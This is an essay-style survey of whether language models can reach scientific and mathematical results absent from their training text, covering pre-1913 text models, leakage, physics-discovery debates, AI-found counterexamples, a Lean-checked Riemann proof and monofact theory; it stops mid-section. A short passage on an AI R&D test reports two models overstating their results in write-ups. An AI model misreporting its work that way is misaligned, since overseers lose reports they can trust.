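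Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried for the discoveries themselves. His model, Machina Mirabilis, learned from text written before 1900, and he wanted it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. As 张 reports, Hla described phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons without giving each one more energy, whereas light of a higher frequency does give each one more. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light arrives in packets, or quanta, with an energy proportional to its frequency ν, so that an electron escapes with at most

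E = hν − W

where h is Planck's constant and W is the energy needed to leave the metal.

The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to the idea of a quantum, but it does not explain the observations because it lacks the link between energy and frequency. The idea may not have been new either, because nineteenth-century physicists already wrote about pulses in the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Most of the model's other attempts failed. According to 张, it produced plausible physical language but was mostly imitating historical texts and did not understand how the phenomena were related.

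Even the near miss might be partly due to modern text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note that the post-training of Hla's model, which they call GPT-1900, used answers written by modern models. They took more care to keep modern text out of their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of English dating from 1700 to 1913. In its post-training examples, every word of an answer, except for a short list of words such as "the", had to come from a passage written before the cutoff. They tested the model's language skills and how well it kept to its cutoff.

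### Leakage past the cutoff

Leakage occurs when material from after the cutoff gets into the training text. When talkie was asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal laws, though it dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933, when Congress passed them. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have guessed the names of the laws.

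Old books often come with newer text attached, such as library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes. Catalogue dates can also mislead. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both to periodicals that the catalogue had dated by the year of their first volume.

Besides measuring surprise, they checked for leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The table gives the percentage of events for which each model could add correct information to the question, with or without the right year. The figures are for post-trained versions.

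| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |

The low figures in the last column are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. GPT-1900 could say something correct about only one in seven of the events it was supposed to know, so it could easily have learned from leaked documents without being able to answer questions about them. Luo and colleagues point out that this test can reveal much leakage only if the model is good at recall.

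In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) had worse problems with Classical Chinese, where collections of old books often give no dates. Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model's training text was supposed to stop at 1840, but when Liu gave the model the names of the imperial reigns up to that year, it began to write the name of the next reign.

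Liu built a cleaner collection, trained a new model on it and tested the model on a twentieth-century chronicle of the years 1645 to 1911. The model's surprise, divided by that of a modern model on the same passages, was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%. Four modern models showed almost no rise. In a smaller version of the experiment, adding later court records to the training text cut the rise from 33% to 16%, so the surprise does depend on which documents the model learned from. But a search of the cleaner collection found at least four books written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model had revealed these later texts.

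If a model passed Hassabis's test, a few leaked pages on relativity in its training text could be enough to cast doubt on the result. Leakage can't explain why models have failed, because it could only have helped them.

### The argument that models cannot make the leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models could not pass a test that asks them for discoveries made after their training text was written. He divides reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction and asks which of them produced general relativity.

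Zahavy argues that Einstein did not reach general relativity by induction, because the data gave no reason to look for a new theory. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration and its response to gravity are equal to about one part in a billion, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, or 538 million arcseconds, so the error is less than one part in ten million. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy points out that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing left to reduce. Much of the evidence that now supports general relativity, including the bending of starlight near the Sun, came later.

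It was not deduction either, since a theory's axioms are the premises from which deduction starts. Zahavy does think, though, that a modern model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, perhaps faster than Einstein did. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly reached the right equations but abandoned them, because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. This mistake delayed them by two years. A model might also have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

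The remaining kind of inference is abduction. Guessing that rain has wet a lawn is also abduction, but it only requires choosing a familiar cause, whereas Einstein had to invent a principle. He imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rises to meet them all at once, just as if they were falling. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable, which he called the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein took this step by simulating bodily experience, and that a language model cannot take it because it has only words. He suggests giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds in which they could, for example, cut the lift's cable. His argument is about physics, and he allows that abduction may take a different form in mathematics.

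The case against induction applies better to a system that learns from the positions of planets than to one that learns from documents. Astronomers had written for decades about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit because, though tiny, it was much larger than their measurement errors. Physicists had also written about the conflict between Newton's and Maxwell's theories. These discussions would give a model trained on them reasons to look for a new theory, even if they didn't specify which one.

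Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is also too late, because a complete collection of physics journals up to then would include the step that Zahavy says a model cannot take. Einstein thought of the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it in a review article he was then writing. (A model limited to English, as talkie and TypewriterLM are, might miss the article, which was in German.) Much of the remaining work was the kind that Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do. Hla's model had the same help, because he put the lift in the prompt, and it still failed, so its failure is poor evidence for a lack of abduction in particular.

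### Whether the leap needs a body

Several replies dispute the claim about bodily experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck's work of 1900 on the light that hot objects emit. Classical physics gave every mode of vibration an average energy of kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since the number of modes grows without limit as the frequency rises, a hot object ought to emit an infinite amount of energy. Planck supposed that energy is exchanged only in units of hν, which changes the average energy to

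hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

In Planck's formula, an oscillator's average energy is 99.5% of the classical value when hν is a hundredth of kT, and less than 0.05% of it when hν is ten times kT. High frequencies therefore contribute very little, and the total energy is finite. Planck did not need to imagine any sensations to take this step.

Balani and Panda describe two further objections. Zheng-Xin notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived the equations of general relativity from special relativity and quantum field theory, largely by deduction. (This shows that another route exists, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1911, so a model trained only on text from before then could not have taken it.) Farmer suggests that some abductions consist of recognizing that two separately developed ideas are the same, which may need only a good diagram. The equality of inertial and gravitational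 mass could be an example.

Together these replies cast doubt on the idea that scientific invention always needs a body. Balani and Panda still think that models lack something essential. They argue that a system can invent an axiom only if maintaining an error uses more of some physical resource as the error grows, and that a language model does the same amount of computation whether its answer is right or wrong. They cite an experiment in which a Llama model answered 100% of questions correctly on familiar physics tasks and 17% on unfamiliar ones. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was almost the same for both.

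That experiment is evidence that the model could not tell when it was likely to be wrong, which would be a serious handicap for a scientist. It doesn't show that the remedy is for errors to use more energy. Planck lost years of work to his errors, but nobody has shown that his brain used more energy when he calculated from a false theory. Errors also affect a model during training, when a larger loss usually changes the weights more. Balani and Panda propose tests of their theory but have not carried them out. Their example is also less clear-cut than they make it, since they acknowledge that Planck had a formula that fitted the measurements before he explained it. He was looking for the reason behind a known pattern, and part of the work was induction.

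### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned a pattern would also learn the law behind it. They trained a network about the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary positions. It predicted each planet's next position very accurately, but when they examined what it had learned about forces, they did not find Newton's law, under which gravity weakens with the square of distance. 张 reports that the model produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. Leading language models gave similarly incoherent laws, according to Still Water's *AI Planetary World Model Error (Harvard/MIT)*, a blog post about the study.

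In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the result to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Both could predict the orbits of planets, but Newton's ideas also applied to new problems.

Good predictions do not always reveal a law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives an example with circular orbits. Suppose the pull towards the Sun at distance r is 1/r² under one law and r under another. At a distance of 1, both give a pull of 1, so a planet that starts there at the right speed follows the same circle under either law. At a distance of 2, the pulls are 0.25 and 2. Someone who saw only the circle could not choose between the two laws, however well they reasoned. But real planets move in ellipses with the Sun to one side of the centre, and these orbits favour the first law, which is Newton's. The model in the orbital experiment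 did not find the right law even though the data supported it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones. By the end, its representation of space was still too imprecise to measure distance, so it could not work out how gravity depends on distance.

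Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It found Newton's forces only when they also restricted it to the most recent positions. Two positions are enough because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

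A network given a long record of the orbit can continue the curve, but one given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force.

Simple changes to its design enabled a network to find a law it had previously missed, so the original result does not show that such networks are incapable of finding it. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and they built in part of Newton's physics, the assumption that the immediate past is enough to determine what happens next. The network did not have to discover that part itself.

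### How much the failures prove

The models trained only on old text are very weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues tested them on school science questions, most of which have four possible answers. On the harder set, talkie scored 35.6%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and GPT-1900 23.9%, which is about the score from guessing. The questions' modern wording explains part of this. When the researchers rewrote a different test in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. But a model that can barely answer school science questions was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, so its failure is almost no evidence of what a stronger model would do.

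The strongest modern models are far more capable. One solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems that would each take an expert about a day, according to Чанг (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article. Models have also made discoveries, including in particle physics, as Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes. But their training text includes general relativity, so nobody can give them Hassabis's test. Training an equally strong model on old text may be impossible because so little of it exists. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT.

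A stronger model might fail too, but that would not show that it can't reason from evidence. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 could reason from evidence and had access to the same journals as Einstein, yet hardly any of them made progress towards general relativity. Einstein himself needed eight years. The test is therefore informative mainly if a model passes.

A model that reasoned well could also fail the test. Chang quotes the physicist Marcela Carena, who says experiments are needed because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity. A model that reached Nordström's theory from the evidence of 1911 would have failed the test, even though its reasoning would have been remarkable.

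Turing's 1936 result may be a fairer target for a model like talkie. He proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in formal logic, whether that statement is provable. The logician Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion independently that year, which suggests that the answer could be worked out from the existing literature. The result is also a mathematical proof, so a model would not need an experiment to establish it.

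## Results absent from the training text

In *Dwarkesh's Question*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok relayed the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's question of why models that had memorized almost everything people have written hadn't connected any of it into a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice, for instance, that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure. Tabarrok had joked in 2023 that the models had already made such connections and nobody had asked them. By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel had received no good answers.

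The experiments on combining facts suggest part of an answer, since a model usually connects facts only when someone asks it a question and it reasons in writing. In 2026 developers asked much stronger models hard questions and let them reason at length, and the models made discoveries in mathematics. Unlike the models with historical cutoffs, these had learned from modern text, but that text did not contain the answers.

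### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking a large grid until one of its longer distances became the unit. Almost every point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and swapping the two numbers or changing their signs gives the same distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes the unit therefore gives about 8n pairs.

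The number 65 works well because of how its prime factors behave. Treat each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers 5 and 13 are no longer prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives, for example,

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

and both products lie √65 from zero. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices but requires a larger grid. The best compromise gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

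Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models, given a collection of Erdős's problems, had disproved it by constructing sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Computer experiments on small sets would hardly have revealed the extra factor of n^0.014, which reaches 10 only when n is about 10⁷¹.

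### What was known and what was new

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Erdős used more and more primes within the Gaussian integers, while the model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems. In a suitable system of size f, one ordinary prime splits into f pairs of factors, which gives 2^f choices, compared with only two for 5 in the Gaussian integers. The numbers in such a system form a pattern in a space made up of f planes, and the construction projects part of that pattern onto a single plane.

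This turns a slowly fading gain into a permanent one. Suppose that a set built from a system of size f has C^f points, and that each point has on average c^f others at distance 1, where c is greater than 1. Since n = C^f, the average number of neighbours is

c^f = n^(log c / log C)

which is a fixed power of n however large the set becomes. With C = 1,000,000 and c = 2, for example, the power is about 0.05.

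Unique factorization fails in many of these systems, so some choices of factors don't yield a usable number. If each factor may appear up to k times, the construction yields at least (k + 1)^f / h numbers of the right kind, where h, the class number, measures how badly unique factorization fails. If h grows too fast, this bound is too small to be useful. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of systems in which h is at most r^(2f) for some fixed r. The count is then at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f, and a large enough k makes the base as large as the argument requires.

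Most of these ideas were already in the literature. Number theorists had long used Golod and Shafarevich's sequences, and coding theorists had built codes from them. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make infinitely many primes split throughout such a sequence, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. The new step was to let the size of the number system grow in a problem about points in a plane.

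Sawin explains why the step was easy to miss, though it looks natural in hindsight. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any single larger system, and then adding points as Erdős did, gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found the prospect "very scary". Timothy Gowers had also thought about the problem a little, but he considered the conjecture very likely to be true and never thought of trying to disprove it.

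The model spent most of its written reasoning trying to construct a counterexample. If it had repeated the most common view of the problem in its training text, it would have agreed with Erdős.

### What people and repeated search contributed

The model wrote the mathematical argument in one attempt. OpenAI's staff had chosen the problems, and they used Codex, another of the company's systems, to improve the explanation. The nine outside mathematicians found that a single prime was enough where the model had used many. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes the group could have found a counterexample with a similar amount of work. But she says that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

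Another model reached the same idea through a more organized search. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that worked on the problem for 15 rounds. The system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round into the next. The resulting 22-page draft contained the central construction of OpenAI's proof. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the search.

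In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, inputs that are close together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that distant inputs must then give different outputs too.

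Terence Tao gives the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. It sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, a reader can check by hand that the last line is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

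Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this map, because around 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel. He explains most of why the map works with fairly simple algebra. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, so a map that multiplies such pairs sends three inputs to one output. The difficult part is restricting the inputs so that they behave like ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason why this is possible.

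As with the unit distance problem, people helped choose the question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. They also confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange with Claude a couple of days after the discovery of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The blogger asked what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude objected that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". Claude had accurately reported an out-of-date record. The mathematics it had learned already implied that the conjecture was false, but a model asked about the history of a problem has no reason to try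 to solve it.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean source code.

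Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and earlier steps. People who rely on the result therefore don't have to trust the author or follow the argument. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17 million lines of code on four grounds:

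- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

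A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so a programmer could prove a trivial statement and call it the Riemann hypothesis. In this case, people had written the statement well before the proof, as part of the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing an account for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses in place of parts of the Lean code, so mathematicians could be sure of the result before they had a full explanation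 of it.

Some researchers already wait for the computer check before announcing a result. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results in Lean. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had just published three related results from his work with Alpöge, but held back another because Lean had not finished checking it.

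### The conclusion follows whatever the process

A checked proof establishes the strongest form of the support claim, because its conclusion follows from axioms that the training text contains. Adding premises cannot make a valid argument invalid, so this kind of support also avoids the difficulty with total evidence. Experts had believed Erdős's conjecture for eighty years, and their belief was evidence for it, but that evidence became irrelevant once there was a proof that he was wrong.

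The check does not depend on how the model found the proof. If a program wrote random strings of symbols and a kernel discarded every string except a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, any string that remained would be as good a proof as Alpöge's. A model might reach a valid proof by a lucky guess, by imitation or through written reasoning full of mistakes, so people who deny that models reason can accept the theorem without changing their minds. The kernel rejects any proof that breaks the rules of logic, although Højer is right that the training loss does not require a model to follow them.

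A long valid proof is some evidence about how it was produced, because it is hard to write one by accident. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would produce a correct 200-step argument less than once in a billion attempts. OpenAI's model wrote its disproof in one attempt, and it could not have copied the argument, because no document contained it. The most likely explanation is that the model could usually tell which steps followed from which.

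The strength of this evidence depends on the number of failures, which outsiders seldom see. Wood stresses that the unit distance result does not show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for models to convince people they have a proof than to produce a correct one. A proof-checking kernel rejects false proofs, but it does not show how often models succeed.

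The sensitivity claim is hard to apply here because nobody can make a theorem false and see whether the model's answer changes. One can still ask a model to prove a false statement. The model might write a persuasive argument, but the kernel would reject it. The model and kernel together are therefore sensitive to whether an argument is valid, even if the model alone is not.

### Facts that appear only once

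Few discoveries outside mathematics can be accompanied by a proof, so if a model suggests that a compound conducts electricity or that a drug relieves a symptom, someone has to test it by experiment. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ask how many such suggestions we should expect to be true.

Uzunoglu and colleagues begin with a statistical estimate from 1953, known as Good–Turing. Suppose that 10,000 documents each state one fact, and that 2,000 of these facts appear only once. The chance that the next document will state a new fact is then about 2,000/10,000, or 20%. The reasoning is that if many facts have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared yet. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the facts that appear once "monofacts".

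Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to argue that language models must sometimes produce falsehoods. A well-calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in its source, so in this example it should give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training text. Nearly all such statements are false, because each person has one birthday and there are 364 other possible dates. If nothing distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, almost every unseen statement the model produces will be false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under these assumptions the model would also discover almost nothing.

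Science is more orderly than a list of birthdays, and known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier, a set of unseen claims that the training text makes plausible but does not settle. Given the training text, each claim on the frontier has a probability of being true (its posterior) between α and β. Suppose that a share F of what a model generates consists of frontier claims, and that their average posterior is γ, weighted by how often the model generates each. Then

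expected discoveries = γF

expected falsehoods on the frontier = (1 − γ)F

The ratio of the two is γ/(1 − γ). Because γ lies between α and β,

α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries per falsehood ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every posterior on the frontier is 1/2, both bounds equal 1, and the model should produce one falsehood for each discovery. If every posterior is 1/10, both bounds are (1/10)/(9/10) = 1/9, and it should produce nine falsehoods for each discovery. Any claims it generates from beyond the frontier will add falsehoods.

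These bounds also apply to people, since they depend only on how strongly the evidence supports each claim. A perfect reasoner who announced every idea with a posterior probability of 1/10 would be wrong nine times out of ten, but she would describe the ideas as guesses. A model that states them as facts misrepresents its evidence, even when it has chosen good candidates.

The ratio of false results to true ones matters most where checking is expensive. Nine false proofs for each true one are a small nuisance if a proof assistant's kernel can check them, but nine failed clinical trials for each successful drug would be a serious loss. This may partly explain why models' results in mathematics were the first to answer Patel's question so clearly, although his own example was a medical cure.

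The framework does not describe the mathematical discoveries very well. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat claims with a posterior near 1 as obvious and group them with what the training text already states. Known mathematics implied that Erdős's conjecture was false, so a perfect reasoner would have given its falsity a posterior of 1, yet most experts thought the conjecture was true. A theory of discovery also needs to account for conclusions that the evidence fully supports but nobody has noticed.

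### New materials and edits to DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their theory by varying the proportion of monofacts in fine-tuning data. They used two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, with training cutoffs in June and August 2024. For the materials task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure without the identities of its atoms, and had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy.

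Here a monofact was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so neither would count if both were present. The researchers trained on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. With 16 attempts at each formula, gpt-oss-20b succeeded as follows:

| Share of monofacts in training | Formulas found | Formulas found without the crystal structure |
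|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

To check that greater variety in the training data had not caused the increase, the researchers always drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements and changed only how many of the sets occurred once. Success still rose with the share of monofacts. Success stayed roughly flat when they repeated the second stage of training three or five times, which made the model's probabilities less accurate. Their theory predicts this, because its lower bound on discoveries falls as calibration gets worse.

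In the DNA task, a model received a sequence of 200 letters and had to name the single edit that would produce specified levels of activity in three types of human cell. The first stage of training used 20,000 examples. A sequence counted as a monofact if it shared at most 150 letters with any other. Both models found more of the correct edits as the share of monofacts rose. However, models trained only on DNA did much worse at naming materials, whatever their share of monofacts.

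The model found more than a fifth of the formulas with no monofacts, so monofacts account for only a modest part of its success. When gpt-oss-20b received only the list of elements, it found 13.9% of the formulas but made about 14 different guesses for each target, or roughly 100 for each correct one. Some of the other guesses may be real materials, since the researchers counted only an exact match with the database as a discovery.

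More monofacts meant more falsehoods when the test materials came from the same copy of the database as the training data. With the newer materials, 98 to 99% of the model's guesses were already formulas absent from its training data, and a higher share of monofacts made more of those guesses correct.

### Noticing a false result

An experiment can show whether a machine learning idea works, but running it takes time and money. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

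In some runs, a share of the results were plausible but false, and an agent counted as spotting a false result if it immediately asked to repeat the study. When Cui showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether the results were scientifically valid, many did little better than chance. Agents could do even worse during a long investigation. A model that can't recognize false results would have trouble checking its own discoveries.

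### Whether models can leave their training distribution

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that such failures reflect limits that no increase in a model's size or training data can overcome. In their view, a language model can only interpolate between its training examples. They place a task beyond the model's "novelty horizon" if it requires information from after the training cutoff, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

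The evidence comes from one experiment on a short circuit containing diodes. The researchers asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program to generate realistic measurements, then compared the program's output with real measurements. In the real circuit, noise in the voltage and current readings caused deviations from Ohm's law of about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data, the discrepancy was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other. When the researchers described the full procedure, the program kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, missing the range where the diodes matter.

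The model did badly, but leaving noise out of a simulation is a mistake that a student might make and correct. One model's poor simulation of one circuit cannot show that every language model is confined to a particular region, especially as Kimuya and colleagues never measure where the edge of that region lies.

The mathematical results are a problem for their argument. If the disproof of Erdős's conjecture lay outside the convex hull, a language model has gone outside it. If it lay inside, on the grounds that the ingredients were already in the literature, then the hull contains answers that excellent mathematicians failed to find for eighty years, and staying inside it is not much of a restriction. The condition about time also fails as a general rule, because models found the disproof and some of the formulas for the new materials, even though neither the disproof nor the materials' database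 entries existed at the model's cutoff.

A weaker version of the argument is sound. If the training text does not settle a question about the physical world, a model can only guess, and someone has to take a measurement. Models also tend to do worse on unfamiliar material. In Cui's tests, agents scored lower on papers published after the agents' training cutoffs, which suggests that memory accounted for part of their success on older papers. But this decline is a matter of degree and does not imply that models can never reach results absent from their training text.

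Gowers suggests that a more useful measure of how far a result lies from what experts already know is how much of a hint they would need to find it. He thinks the hints for the unit distance problem would be short, and would include looking for a counterexample, generalizing Erdős's construction, and trying number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. In Alon and colleagues' paper, he guesses that Guth and Katz's celebrated earlier proof about distances between points would have required many more. In May he thought it possible that models had an advantage mainly on problems whose solutions need few hints, though he did not expect this to last. A similar estimate for the Riemann hypothesis will be hard to make until people can read the proof.

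## Forecast probabilities checked against one another

A proof-checking kernel can test a proof as soon as a model has written it, but researchers can't check a forecast against the outcome until the event has happened. Until then, they can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning it, at least one of the figures is wrong, whoever wins.

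### Rules for probabilities drawn from the same evidence

Probabilities that come from the same evidence have to fit together. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explain this in terms of possible worlds. All questions concern the same world, and a reasoner is uncertain which of the possible worlds it is. Its answers should therefore fit a single distribution over those worlds, which means that they obey these rules:

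- Negation: P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
- Conjunction: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), so A and B together can't be more probable than either alone
- Disjunction: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- Total probability: P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B assuming A is true. In the earlier lawn example, it rains on 30% of nights and the sprinkler runs on 10% of the others, so the probability of a wet lawn is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Someone who accepted those figures but put the probability of a wet lawn at 0.5 would be contradicting them.

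An old argument about betting shows why the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and a bettor treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if they win. The bettor will pay 0.60 for a ticket on the event and 0.50 for a ticket against it, or 1.10 in all. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whatever happens. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the bettor loses money by selling both tickets at those prices.

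One objection is that researchers ask each question in a separate conversation. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, point out that the axioms of probability alone don't require answers from separate contexts to agree. A system that searches the web for each question may also find different articles each time. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different components of an AI agent estimated the chances of three rival outcomes in the 2026 election for governor of New York at 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24. These add up to 1.33, although no component had contradicted itself.

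If this objection is right, the answers can be inconsistent even though no single answer is mistaken. But it also means that the answers are not all conclusions from one body of evidence, and anyone who reads them as what the written record implies is assuming that they are.

### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

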